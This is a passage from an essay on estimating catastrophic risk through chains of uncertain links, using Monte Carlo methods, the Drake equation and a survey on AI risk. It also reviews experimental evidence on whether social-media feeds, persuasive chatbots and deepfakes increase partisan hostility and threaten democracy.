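Someone who wants a catastrophe to look likely can make the opposite mistake by listing many ways it could happen and giving each a modest-sounding probability. Ten routes at 5 per cent each add up to 50 per cent. If the true figure for each is 0.5 per cent, the total should be about 5 per cent. Harms gives a version with years instead of routes. To survive superintelligence for a century, humanity must survive it in each of 100 years, and 99 per cent may feel like a reasonable guess for the chance of surviving a year as distant as 2093. But using 99 per cent for every year gives only a 37 per cent chance of surviving the century (0.99 to the hundredth power), which would make the probability of doom 63 per cent.

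People who avoid extreme probabilities can therefore underestimate a likely event when they divide it into stages, and overestimate an unlikely catastrophe when they divide it into routes. They can even overestimate a single chain if its links are improbable enough. An expert who gives each of three links 5 per cent, because the correct figure of 0.1 per cent sounds overconfident, makes the product 125,000 times too large. Risk-factor arguments may be especially prone to overestimation, because they involve many harms, many interactions between them and several possible catastrophes.

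An analyst can check the estimates by merging two neighbouring stages, estimating the merged stage afresh, and comparing the result with the product of the two original estimates. If they differ, at least one of the three estimates is wrong. Kaufman gives a similar check for different routes to the same outcome. Someone who puts the chance of war at 50 per cent overall, and also puts the chances of war with Russia and war with China at 50 per cent each, is inconsistent unless the country would only ever fight both at once.

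### A common cause

A common cause affects several links at once. Suppose that in half of all possible decades the great powers have reliable hotlines and officials who know each other, and in the other half they don't. Good communication makes a quarrel less likely to become a war, and a war less likely to become nuclear:

| | Good communication | Poor communication | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
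| Effect of hostility on the probability of war | 0.002 | 0.018 | 0.01 |
| Effect of war on the probability of a nuclear exchange | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Product of the two effects | 0.00004 | 0.00324 | 0.00164 |

The averages are the same as in the running example. Multiplying them gives 0.001, but the true average effect is 0.00164 because both links are strong in the same decades. This raises the contribution of AI in media from 1 to 1.64 in a million. If poor communication strengthened all four links in the same proportion, the contribution would be 5.2 in a million.

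A common cause can also reduce the contribution. If hostility mattered most for war in the decades when war was least likely to become nuclear, the combined effect of these two links would be 0.00036, and the contribution would be 0.36 in a million. The analyst should look for anything that plausibly affects more than one link, estimate the links separately for each value it could take, multiply within each case, and then average across cases.

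### Overlapping routes

Routes can depend on each other as well. Suppose public anger would prevent leaders from compromising in 30 per cent of serious crises, and fake videos would mislead them in 20 per cent. The share of crises that go wrong in at least one of these ways is:

P(anger or videos) = P(anger) + P(videos) − P(both)

If the two problems are independent, both occur in 6 per cent of crises, and at least one occurs in 44 per cent. If fake videos mislead only leaders whose public is already angry, at least one occurs in 30 per cent, and the videos add nothing to the total. The total would be 50 per cent only if the two problems never occurred together.

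This correction hardly matters for very small contributions. In the running example, one route adds one in a million through hostility and another adds two in a million through fake videos, so the overlap between them is negligible. But both routes share the same last two links. If a great-power war is only a third as likely to become nuclear as the analyst thinks, both contributions shrink by two thirds, and the total falls from three in a million to one. Similarly, if an assessment has ten routes through nuclear war, all ten depend on a single estimate of how likely a war is to become nuclear, even though they can look like separate arguments.

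### How errors grow along a chain

Suppose the analyst's figure for each of n links could be too high or too low by a factor of k. If the errors are independent, some will cancel out, and the product could be off by a factor of about:

k^√n

If the errors are fully shared, so that every link is too high or too low together, nothing cancels, and the factor is:

k^n

The square root appears because logarithms turn the product into a sum, and the spread of a sum of n independent errors grows with √n. If the errors are identical, the spread grows with n.

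The running example has four links. Suppose each estimate has a 90 per cent range from a third of its value to three times its value, so the range for the effect of hostility on war, for instance, is 0.33 to 3 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the 90 per cent range for the contribution extends by a factor of 3² = 9 in each direction, from 0.11 to 9 in a million. If the errors are fully shared, the factor is 3⁴ = 81 and the range is 0.012 to 81 in a million.

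The errors in the estimates for different links are probably correlated to some extent. One analyst usually makes all the estimates, and someone who is pessimistic about social media may also be pessimistic about diplomacy and about recovery after a nuclear war. Using different experts for different links helps, but not if they all belong to the same intellectual community.

One poorly understood link can account for most of the uncertainty. If the last link could be off by a factor of 30 and the other three by a factor of 3, independently, the product could be off by a factor of about 49. Knowing the other three links exactly would only reduce this to 30, while reducing the last link's uncertainty to a factor of 3 would reduce it to 9. A researcher with one year should therefore usually work on the most uncertain link, even if another would be easier to study.

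### Why the mean exceeds the median

If the true contribution is equally likely to be above or below an estimate of one in a million, that estimate is the median. The mean can be much larger. For example, if the true value is equally likely to be nine times the estimate or a ninth of it, the mean is (9 + 0.11) / 2, or about 4.6 times the estimate. This is because an underestimate by a factor of nine leaves out eight in a million, while an overestimate by the same factor adds less than one in a million.

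Analysts often describe errors of this kind with a lognormal distribution, which means that the logarithm of the value follows the familiar bell curve. For a lognormal distribution:

mean = median × e^(σ²/2)

where σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm. If a factor of 3 marks the 90 per cent range for one link, then σ = ln 3 / 1.645, or about 0.67. For four links, σ is twice as large with independent errors and four times as large with fully shared ones. The last two columns below show the results for the running example, in catastrophes per million decades.

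| Errors in the four links | Median | 90 per cent range | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1 | 0.11 to 9 | 2.4 |
| Half shared (correlation of 0.5) | 1 | 0.03 to 32 | 9 |
| Fully shared | 1 | 0.012 to 81 | 35 |

The formula slightly overstates the last mean, because it allows a link to raise a probability by more than 100 percentage points. Capping each risk difference at 1 lowers the mean to about 33 in a million.

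With fully shared errors, the highest 5 per cent of cases account for more than four fifths of the mean. A critic who says the contribution is probably tiny and a defender who says the expected contribution is substantial can therefore both be right, and they may agree about every link. But the defender's figure depends heavily on the distribution far from the median, where there is the least evidence, so small changes in the assumptions can change it greatly.

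### Monte Carlo simulation

Formulas like these only work for convenient distributions. When one link has a lognormal range, another has a cap and a third depends on a common cause, analysts use Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws possible values at random and repeats the calculation many times:

1. Give each link a distribution, such as a lognormal one with a median of 0.05 and a 90 per cent range from 0.017 to 0.15.
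2. Draw one value for each link. If the links share a common cause, draw its state first, then draw the links from the distributions that apply in that state.
3. Replace any impossible value, such as a risk difference above 1, with the nearest possible one.
4. Multiply the values and record the product.
5. Repeat perhaps 100,000 times, then sort the products to find the median and the 90 per cent range, and average them to find the mean.

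Three draws for the running example might look like this:

| A to B | B to C | C to D | D to E | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 1.2 in a million |
| 0.08 | 0.004 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.64 in a million |
| 0.12 | 0.025 | 0.24 | 0.05 | 36 in a million |

Every value in the third row is within the 90 per cent range for its link, but all four are high, so the contribution is 36 times the median. The median of the three results is 1.2 in a million and the mean is 12.6 in a million. Rows like the third are uncommon when the errors are independent and much more common when they are shared.

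Running a simulation does not improve the distributions the analyst chose. The simulated mean can also be unstable, because it depends on a few extreme draws. With only 1,000 draws and fully shared errors, it could easily be off by 40 per cent, so the analyst should run the simulation several times and compare the results.

### An empty galaxy

The best-known use of this method on a long chain of guesses is about extraterrestrial life. The Fermi paradox is that a galaxy with so many stars ought to contain other civilisations, yet we see none. Astronomers often estimate the number of civilisations with the Drake equation, which multiplies seven factors, including the rate at which stars form, the fraction of suitable planets that develop life, and how long civilisations remain detectable. In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) argue that the paradox comes from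 using a single number for each factor.

Sandberg and colleagues start with a simplified example. The probability that intelligent life arises at a star is the product of nine factors, each of which could be anywhere from 0 to 0.2. Using the midpoint of 0.1 for all nine gives one in a billion, or an average of 100 inhabited stars in a galaxy of 100 billion. The probability of an empty galaxy would then be about 4 in 10⁴⁴. When they drew the nine factors at random, 21 per cent of the simulated galaxies were empty. The mean is still 100 inhabited stars, but the median is only about nine, because a few crowded galaxies pull up the average.

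Sandberg and colleagues then used ranges based on current science. The origin of life was by far the most uncertain factor, with a plausible range of at least 200 orders of magnitude. The mean number of detectable civilisations in our galaxy was 27 million and the median was 0.32, with a 52 per cent probability that we are alone in the galaxy. They treated the factors as independent, and report that the two kinds of correlation they tested had only a modest effect.

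This is a convincing answer to whether an empty galaxy should surprise us, which depends on how much of the distribution lies near zero. An analyst of existential risk usually wants to know instead how probable the catastrophe is, all things considered. The mean is that probability, and in the simplified example the uncertainty left it unchanged.

### A survey about AI, and the wrong average

In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates applied the method to philosopher Joe Carlsmith's six-step model of AI catastrophe. Bates surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. They estimated the probability of each step, assuming the earlier ones had occurred. The average answers ranged from 57 per cent, for AI growing powerful enough to disempower humanity, to 97 per cent, for strong incentives to build and use advanced AI. Multiplying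 the six averages gave an 18.7 per cent risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI.

The respondents' direct estimates of the same risk averaged 23.2 per cent. The gap between staged and direct estimates was wider among the experts, at 29.6 against 39.1 per cent. Splitting the risk into stages may have lowered the result, as Yudkowsky would expect, or the respondents may have been thinking of routes outside the model when they answered directly.

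Bates simulated thousands of sets of answers by picking one respondent's answer at random for each of the six steps and multiplying them together. One very low answer makes the product small, and high answers to the other steps can't make up for it, because a probability can't exceed 100 per cent. More than half of the simulated risks were below 3 per cent. Bates's headline figure of 1.6 per cent is a geometric mean (the nth root of the product of n numbers) calculated from the odds.

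A geometric mean is the wrong summary for most decisions. Suppose your parachute is equally likely to come from a factory whose parachutes fail one time in 10 or from one whose parachutes fail one time in 100,000. The geometric mean of the two risks is 0.1 per cent, but your probability of dying is their ordinary mean, about 5 per cent. The ordinary mean of the simulated AI risks was about 9.6 per cent, six times the headline figure.

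A geometric mean can still be a sensible way to pool several people's forecasts of the same event, because it keeps one extreme answer from dominating. The simulation mixes the two tasks. Its distribution describes how much respondents disagree, but Bates interprets it as a distribution over worlds we might live in.

Mixing the respondents' answers also removes the dependence between each person's answers. Suppose one person gives 90 per cent at all six steps and another gives 10 per cent. Multiplying each person's answers gives 53 per cent and one in a million, which average 27 per cent. If we choose between their answers at random for each step, the average product is 0.5 to the sixth power, or 1.6 per cent. The real respondents disagreed less consistently than these two. Keeping each person's six answers together still raises the ordinary mean from 9.6 to about 17 per cent, though missing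 answers may explain part of the difference.

Bates is right that the whole distribution matters, and makes a good case for research into whether we live in a high-risk or a low-risk world. Such research is more valuable when the possible risks are far apart, because the answer is more likely to change what governments or funders do. But until we know which world we live in, funders should plan for the mean risk.

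### Links that might point the other way

A lognormal distribution can't include negative values, so all the ranges above assume that every link raises the risk. This is doubtful for the link from hostility to war, since hostility might make leaders more cautious.

Suppose the analyst gives a 70 per cent probability that hostility raises the risk of war and a 30 per cent probability that it lowers the risk by the same amount. The mean effect is then 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 times the original one, so the mean contribution of AI in media falls by 60 per cent. If a second link is equally uncertain in direction, and independent of the first, the mean contribution falls to 0.4 × 0.4, or 16 per cent of its original value. The chain can also raise the risk if both links are negative, but its defenders would have little reason to rely on that case.

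In a simulation, the analyst draws the sign of each doubtful link along with its size. With one doubtful link and fully shared errors in the sizes, the 90 per cent range for the running example becomes −13 to 50 in a million, and the mean is about 13 in a million. An assessment should separately report the probability of a negative contribution, which is 30 per cent here, because that is the probability that reducing AI in media would make catastrophe more likely by this route. A funder might accept great uncertainty about how much good a project will do but still want to know how likely it is to do harm.

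### Routes that nobody has drawn

A simulation varies the numbers in a model but not its structure. If the diagram has no arrow for fake videos, even a million draws will omit their effect, and the resulting range will be too narrow. Harms makes this complaint about Bentham's Bulldog's five stages. Besides misuse, he lists a gradual loss of human influence and a single rogue AI that holds humanity hostage while all other AIs behave well. He also thinks we should doubt that anyone has listed all the ways humans could lose power.

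The analyst can add a term for unlisted routes, like the "leak" that Murray and colleagues set to zero, and give it its own range. To inform that range, two groups can list routes separately and compare their lists, much as ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking some and counting how many marked fish appear in a second catch. If one group finds ten routes and the other finds eight, with four in common, the second group found 40 per cent of the first group's routes. If it also found about 40 per cent of all routes, there are about 20, and the groups have missed about six. The true total is probably higher, because both groups will tend to find the obvious routes.

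The number of missing routes doesn't show how much risk they add, and some may reduce it. A range that includes a guess about unlisted routes is also much harder to check than one based on studied links. The analyst should therefore give the two ranges separately, so that readers who distrust the guess can still use the range without it.

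## Test the links from AI to political division

The first link of the running example, from AI in media to partisan hostility, is easier to study than the later ones. Researchers can change what thousands of people see online and then ask them how they feel about the other party. Most teams that have done this found small effects or none.

Many studies measure affective polarization as the gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other one on a feeling thermometer from 0 to 100 degrees. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports that this gap has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year in the United States over the past few decades. Other studies use standard deviations, which measure how widely people's answers vary. *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that American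 affective polarization has grown by 0.021 standard deviations a year since 1978. If both trends describe the same change, one standard deviation is about 29 degrees.

This conversion is rough because each team builds its index from different questions. Stray and colleagues report a result of 1.5 degrees on the thermometer and 0.027 standard deviations on a broader index, but the index result would convert to only 0.8 degrees. A twofold difference between studies may therefore not reflect a real difference in effect.

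### Leaving Facebook and Instagram

For *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), the economist Hunt Allcott and three colleagues paid Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. Among the 2,897 people they randomized, leaving Facebook lowered affective polarization by 0.06 standard deviations, or about 1.7 degrees, which could easily have been chance. Disagreement about policy fell more clearly, by 0.10 standard deviations.

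For the 2020 election, Allcott and a much larger team recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. The team included researchers at Meta, which owns both platforms. They paid 27 per cent of the users to stay off the platform for six weeks and the rest to stay off for one week. They estimate that leaving either platform lowered affective polarization by about 0.03 standard deviations, or 0.9 degrees. The Facebook result is barely statistically significant on its own, and it is not significant after adjusting for the number of outcomes tested. People who left Facebook spent more time on other apps and knew less about the news, so the experiment compares Facebook with whatever replaced it.

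Leaving Facebook can also make people more hostile. Asimovic and colleagues (2021) paid people in Bosnia and Herzegovina to leave the site during a week of genocide commemorations, and those who left thought worse of other ethnic groups. This seemed to happen mainly where people had few neighbours from those groups, so Facebook may have been one of the few places where they met people from them.

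### Changing what the feed shows

The running example compares today's feeds with chronological ones, and two teams have tested almost exactly this change. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave Facebook and Instagram users chronological feeds for three months around the 2020 election (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*). These users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, though those on Facebook saw fewer insults and slurs. Their affective polarization did not change significantly. Critics later pointed out that Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's ranking during the experiment, so the comparison group did not have the usual algorithm.

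*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) provides independent evidence because the researchers worked without the company. They paid 4,965 American users to use either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. Switching the algorithm on or off did not change affective polarization. But among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching the algorithm on moved their political opinions 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Switching it off had no comparable effect, apparently because the algorithm had led users to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following afterwards.

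This asymmetry matters to anyone who wants to blame the algorithm for what has already happened, because an experiment that switches it off will miss any lasting effect it has already had. But the running example is about a change that companies could make in 2027, so switching it off is the right test. Gauthier and colleagues also found that the algorithm made people more favourable to Russia's position on the war in Ukraine. So a feed can change opinions about a foreign war without making supporters of the two parties more hostile to each other, and the chain leaves out this route, which bypasses B.

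*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) reports another Meta experiment, this one on echo chambers. The experiment reduced posts from politically like-minded sources from 54 to 36 per cent of what people saw. Over three months, this had no measurable effect on any of eight political attitudes, including affective polarization. The results rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more, but an effect of that size would equal nearly six years of the American trend in affective polarization.

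In two experiments, changing people's feeds did affect their hostility towards the other party. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024, later published in *Science*) reports both experiments, which used a browser extension to reorder the feeds of 1,256 X users for a week during the 2024 campaign. A language model identified posts that expressed partisan animosity or antidemocratic attitudes, which made up about a tenth of the average feed. Moving these posts down made people 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party. In the other experiment, adding such posts made people 2.5 degrees colder.

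Both estimates are uncertain, with 95 per cent ranges from almost zero to more than 4 degrees. The participants saw a fair amount of politics on X and had agreed to use it every day, so the effect on an average American is probably smaller.

Stray and colleagues ran the longer test, assigning 9,386 people to their normal feeds or to one of five alternatives on Facebook, X and Reddit for six months. One alternative promoted posts that showed qualities such as compassion and reasoning, and another did this while demoting insults and outrage. A third showed posts that contradicted stereotypes about the parties, a fourth favoured posts likely to appeal to both sides, and the last added news from credible outlets. The alternative feeds narrowed the thermometer gap by 1.5 degrees on average. The clearest effects came from adding news and from promoting constructive posts while demoting hostile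 ones.

| Study | Change | Participants | Duration | Effect on partisan hostility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allcott and three colleagues (2020) | Leave Facebook | 2,897 | 4 weeks | About 1.7 degrees lower, not significant |
| Allcott and colleagues | Leave Facebook | 19,857 | 6 weeks, against 1 | About 0.9 degrees lower, not significant |
| Allcott and colleagues | Leave Instagram | 15,585 | 6 weeks, against 1 | About 0.9 degrees lower, not significant |
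| Guess and colleagues | Chronological feed | About 23,000 on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram | 3 months | No significant change |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Algorithm on or off, X | 4,965 | 7 weeks | No significant change |
| Nyhan and colleagues | Fewer like-minded sources, Facebook | 23,377 | 3 months | No measurable change; less than 3.4 degrees either way |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Fewer hostile posts, X | 727 | 1 week | 2.1 degrees warmer to the other party |
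| Piccardi and colleagues | More hostile posts, X | 529 | 1 week | 2.5 degrees colder to the other party |
| Stray and colleagues | Five alternative rankings, three platforms | 9,386 | 6 months | Gap 1.5 degrees narrower |

The two successful experiments used AI to choose calmer or more informative posts. They are good evidence that the content of a feed affects hostility, but they don't show that removing the ranking software would help, because a chronological feed still includes any angry posts from people's contacts.

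Defenders of the chain might therefore do better to change the lower level of A from chronological feeds to feeds ranked to reduce hostility. The link would be stronger, and companies might accept the change more readily. Stray and colleagues found that their alternatives reduced time spent on Facebook by 0.37 minutes per person per day but increased time spent on X by 0.32 minutes. Defenders would then be arguing that companies use AI badly, which is a different claim from saying that AI in media is dangerous.

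### Forty years and many countries

If ranked feeds were the main cause of partisan hostility, hostility should have risen in most countries when the feeds arrived there. In *Cross-Country Trends in Affective Polarization*, Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro compared surveys from 12 rich democracies over about four decades. Hostility rose fastest in the United States. It rose more slowly in five other countries and fell in six, although people in all 12 had taken up the internet.

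Integrity Institute's *How Much Has Social Media Affected Polarization?* concludes that social media probably doesn't account for most of the increase in American polarization. It notes that polarization had been growing for 20 years before social media existed, that much of the growth since 2014 was among people without internet access, and that a lot of partisan talk still spreads through cable television and talk radio.

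These arguments count strongly against social media as the main cause of political division, but less strongly against it as a contributing cause. Feeds might increase hostility only where there are two large parties and a partisan television industry to supply the material, just as drought may have been more dangerous in Syria than in Jordan. Social media could also affect people without internet access, if television hosts take their subjects from it.

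Lorenz-Spreen, Oswald and colleagues (2023) reviewed 496 articles in *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media and democracy*, the broadest survey of the literature. They found that digital media tend to go with more political participation and knowledge, but also with lower trust, more populism and more polarization, especially in established democracies. Most of the articles report correlations, so the link with polarization may arise because hostile people spend more time arguing online. The review also treats digital media as a whole, so it can't separate the effects of ranked feeds from those of email, news sites or video calls.

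Research outside the rich democracies also suggests caution. In *Social Media Alone Isn't Making Us More Intolerant*, Samet, Arriola and Matanock use evidence from Myanmar to argue against attributing outsized power to a single platform.

### Chatbots that change minds

Chatbots have much larger measured effects than feeds, though on a different outcome. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which typically lasted nine minutes. The most persuasive ordinary model moved their ratings by nearly 12 points on average. A month after one of the experiments, between 36 and 42 per cent of the effect remained.

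The models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information, and the methods that made them more persuasive also made them less accurate. Tailoring the message to the person added less than one point. Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a small open model that could run on a laptop until it was about as persuasive as a leading commercial one. A determined campaign could therefore still use other tools if the main chatbots were restricted, as in the lower level of A.

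Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, tested the same thing on real elections. According to the summary by Vargiu and Nai (2025), *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, more than 2,300 Americans talked to a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump, and support for its candidate rose by 2 to 3 points out of 100. About a third of this increase remained a month later. Conversations about a Massachusetts ballot measure shifted opinions by more than 10 points, presumably because fewer people had firm opinions about it. Chatbots have since improved. The title of a newer paper, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), gives its main finding.

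In both studies, the researchers recruited people to have the conversation. Vargiu and Nai point out that outside an experiment, people can ignore a political chatbot, and that they also hear many competing messages. Suppose a campaign gets one voter in ten to talk to its chatbot, each conversation moves opinion by 2.5 points, and a third of the effect lasts. The average voter then moves by 0.08 points. That could decide a very close election, but it would barely show up in a national opinion survey.

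Persuading people also doesn't necessarily make them more hostile. Lin and colleagues' chatbots had their largest effects on people who initially opposed the candidate, and someone who comes to think slightly better of the other side's candidate may well become less hostile. The chatbots that would increase hostility are those that tell partisans what they already believe or attack the other side, and neither experiment was designed to measure this.

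Other experiments have used chatbots to reduce false beliefs and division. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand had 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory discuss their evidence for it with a language model. Their belief fell by about 20 per cent on average and was still lower two months later. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Tessler and colleagues had a model draft joint statements for small groups that disagreed about British politics. Participants preferred its drafts to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and the groups were less divided afterwards.

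These countervailing paths show that the technology can lower division as well as raise it, but not which effect is larger in practice. The people who most need to hear the evidence against a conspiracy theory are unlikely to ask for it, and campaigns have more money to win votes than to calm people down.

### Fakes in elections

Many commentators expected deepfakes to do serious damage in 2024, when about half the world's population lived in countries with national elections. Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) disagreed in *Misinformation reloaded?*. They argued that generative AI might produce more misinformation, but there is already more than anyone wants to read, and a small group of committed partisans consumes most of it. AI might also make misinformation more convincing, but ordinary editing tools can already make convincing fakes, and lies often spread without them. Finally, AI might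 tailor misinformation to individuals, but tailored messages have had limited effects.

The 2024 elections mostly supported them. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) found no intent to deceive in half the cases, which included satire and candidates' use of AI to translate their own speeches. They thought the makers of the deceptive ones could have produced similar content cheaply without AI. Meta reported that AI content about elections, politics and social topics made up less than 1 per cent of the misinformation its fact-checkers rated during that year's major election periods. There were still serious attempts to deceive, such as the calls that imitated Joe Biden's voice and told Democrats in New Hampshire not to vote in the January primary.

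But such counts include only the fakes that somebody noticed, and they don't measure how the fakes changed anyone's opinion of the other party. Some later evidence also weakens parts of the argument. Wack and colleagues (2025) studied a propaganda site linked to Russia and found that it published more after it began using generative AI, without becoming less persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues' results support Simon, Altay and Mercier on tailored messages, but they also show that long conversations with a well-informed chatbot can influence people, which is not among the three fears.

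Campaigns have used AI more since 2024. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* cites a case study of the 2026 Wisconsin Supreme Court election and a July 2026 NPR story about AI and campaign text messages. Results from 2024 are therefore a weak guide to A, which holds AI in media at its 2026 level. For now, the main reason to believe that synthetic media has made voters more hostile to each other is that it is plausible.

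### Whether hostility damages democracy

The chain holds only if partisan hostility does political damage, such as making voters tolerate reckless leaders or leaving a government unable to manage a crisis. Researchers have tested part of this link by lowering hostility and checking whether other attitudes change.

In *Interventions reducing affective polarization do not necessarily improve anti-democratic attitudes*, Voelkel and colleagues (2023) tested three ways to reduce partisan hostility on a total of 8,385 Americans. They corrected people's false beliefs about the other party, reminded them of friends who supported it, or showed them party leaders getting along. All three made people less hostile, but none clearly reduced support for undemocratic candidates, support for partisan violence, or willingness to put party before democratic rules.

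Broockman, Kalla and Westwood (2023) reached a similar result in *Does affective polarization undermine democratic norms or accountability? Maybe not*. In some of their experiments, participants played a game for money with a partner from the other party, who treated them generously or badly. Their partner's behavior changed how participants felt about that party, but Broockman and colleagues found no sign that it changed their support for democratic norms or their willingness to hold their own representatives to account.

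In the largest test, the Strengthening Democracy Challenge, Voelkel and colleagues (2024) tried 25 short online treatments, chosen from 252 proposals, on 32,059 Americans. Twenty-three of the treatments reduced partisan animosity, but only six reduced support for undemocratic practices and five reduced support for partisan violence. The treatments that reduced animosity most showed sympathetic people from the other side or stressed an identity that both sides share. Those that most reduced support for undemocratic practices corrected false beliefs about what the other side wants or warned of what happens when democracies collapse.

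Hostility and antidemocratic attitudes therefore seem to have partly separate causes. In the feed experiment by Stray and colleagues, hostility fell a little, but support for partisan violence did not change significantly. This is a serious problem for the chain, because if treatments designed by experts can lower hostility without changing what people will tolerate from politicians, a slightly calmer feed probably won't change that either.

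The survey experiments may understate the effect of hostility on democracy for two reasons. First, a ten-minute treatment may change how warmly people answer a survey without changing a loyalty they have had since childhood, so it might not reproduce the effects of a real fall in hostility. Second, politicians usually do the damage, rather than voters. Of the 52 episodes of pernicious polarization that McCoy and Press studied, half ended with a lower rating for the country's democracy, which is much worse than one would expect from the survey experiments. But this correlation may arise partly because leaders who intend to dismantle a democracy have good reason to divide the public first.

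Researchers also disagree about how much support for violence there is to reduce. Earlier survey estimates ranged from 8 to 40 per cent of Americans. Westwood, Grimmer and colleagues (2022), in *Current research overstates American support for political violence*, argued that vague questions and inattentive respondents had inflated these figures. Someone who clicks answers at random will often appear to support violence. When the researchers described specific acts and excluded people who weren't paying attention, the median estimate fell from 18.5 to 2.9 per cent. They also found that inattention had made the relationship between support for violence and its supposed causes look about four times as strong as it was.

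Kalmoe and Mason, whose surveys were among those criticised, replied that general and hypothetical questions are still useful because many people would support violence only under certain conditions, such as after an attack by the other side. The lower figure is probably the better estimate of how many people support violence now, and it still amounts to several million adults. But it is a weaker guide to what people would accept during a national emergency, which is the situation the chain describes.

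### What short experiments miss

Researchers who run these experiments acknowledge that they are short. Matthew Gentzkow, who co-led the Meta deactivation study, told a reporter in an article carried by Nordot that he was not ruling out that Facebook and Instagram affect polarization over longer periods. Nyhan and colleagues say that their design cannot capture effects that built up over years of earlier use.

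The two reranking experiments suggest that most of the effect on an individual arrives quickly and then levels off, although the comparison is loose because the treatments differed. Piccardi and colleagues found an effect of 2.1 degrees after one week, and Stray and colleagues found 1.5 degrees after several months. If each week had added another 2 degrees and nothing had faded, the second figure would have been over 40.

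Effects on society could still be larger, as Stray and colleagues expect. They could not change what people saw on their phones, where most social media use takes place. Users who become less hostile also share less hostile posts, which would calm their friends. Politicians and journalists also write for the algorithm, and no experiment on scattered volunteers would detect a change in what they write. In 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* reported on an internal Facebook document in which a Polish party said that the negative share of its posts had risen from half to 80 per cent after a change in the ranking.

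To test whether a platform's ranking increases political division, researchers could study people who are new to the platform, since they have no earlier exposure to obscure the result. Researchers could also compare politicians' posts and speeches before and after the ranking changes. If a company introduced a new ranking in some regions a year before others, researchers could compare hostility between those regions, including among people who never use the platform. Companies could easily stagger a change this way, but they have little reason to do it unless a regulator requires it.

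Rathje, Asimovic and colleagues, in *Testing the causal impact of social media usage around the globe*, plan to have people in 23 countries reduce their use of social media, which should show whether the small effects found in America are typical. The study will still measure effects on individuals rather than societies. Bowles, Larreguy and colleagues (2025), in *Polarization and Exposure to Cross-Partisan Media in an Electoral Autocracy*, exposed people in Türkiye to media from the other political side for seven months and found that their political views became somewhat more moderate. This suggests that a sustained change of sources can affect people's views, even though a brief one often doesn't.

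### A range for the first link

The analyst has to raise the threshold for B before estimating the link, because McCoy and Press had already classified the United States as perniciously polarized, with a V-Dem score of at least 3, from 2015 onwards. The estimate below uses a threshold that the country has a 40 per cent chance of reaching with AI in media at the lower level, as in the running example.

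The next step is the short-term effect on individuals. Experiments suggest that switching to a chronological feed has almost no effect on the partisan gap, leaving a platform altogether changes it by about a degree, and more carefully designed reranking of the feed changes it by about 2 degrees. A reasonable best guess is that AI in media at its present level adds 0.5 degrees to the gap, with a range from −0.5 to 2.

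The estimate then needs two adjustments, one to cover a decade instead of a few weeks and one to cover a whole society instead of scattered individuals. Each might multiply the effect by between 0.5 and 4, with a middle value of about 1.4. Together, the middle values double the best guess to 1 degree. Treating the uncertainties as independent gives an upper end of about 7.5 degrees.

That is too high given the long-term trends. At the historical rate, hostility will grow by about 6 degrees in a decade, and social media probably accounts for less than half of that, or under 3 degrees. But newer AI may have a larger effect than past trends suggest, so 5 degrees is a fair compromise for the upper end. The lower end is about −1, because ranking software may hide some hostile posts that a chronological feed would show.

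If forecasts of the partisan gap in 2036 follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 8 degrees, each extra degree near the threshold would raise the probability of severe hostility by almost 5 percentage points. But V-Dem's experts judge how supporters of the two parties treat each other, which depends only partly on how people answer a thermometer question. If the connection is a little under half as strong as a perfect one, each degree would add about 2 points.

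| | Effect on the partisan gap | Effect on the probability of severe hostility |
|---|---|---|
| Lower end | −1 degree | −2 percentage points |
| Best guess (median) | 1 degree | 2 percentage points |
| Upper end | 5 degrees | 10 percentage points |

This 90 per cent range is based on judgment. Its mean is nearly 3 percentage points, which is above the best guess because the range extends further upward than downward. The range implies roughly a one-in-five chance that the effect is zero or negative. The invented figure of 5 points in the running example is well inside the range but more than twice the best guess.

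Chatbots and synthetic media are part of A, but the range includes no separate amount for them because the experiments measured persuasion and false belief rather than hostility. A good study of how a year of political conversations with chatbots changes people's feelings about the other party could raise or lower the estimate. The higher threshold also changes the evidence needed for the next link. Showing that countries with a score of 3 are more likely to go to war would no longer be enough, because the chain now depends on the effect of becoming more divided than the United States already is.

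## Test the links from political division to war and from war to catastrophe

With the threshold for B raised, the second link is the claim that a United States even more divided than today's would be more likely to fight China or Russia. No study has measured this. Researchers know more about whether media can lead people to commit violence inside their own country, and it seems that media sometimes can.

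### Radio in the Rwandan genocide

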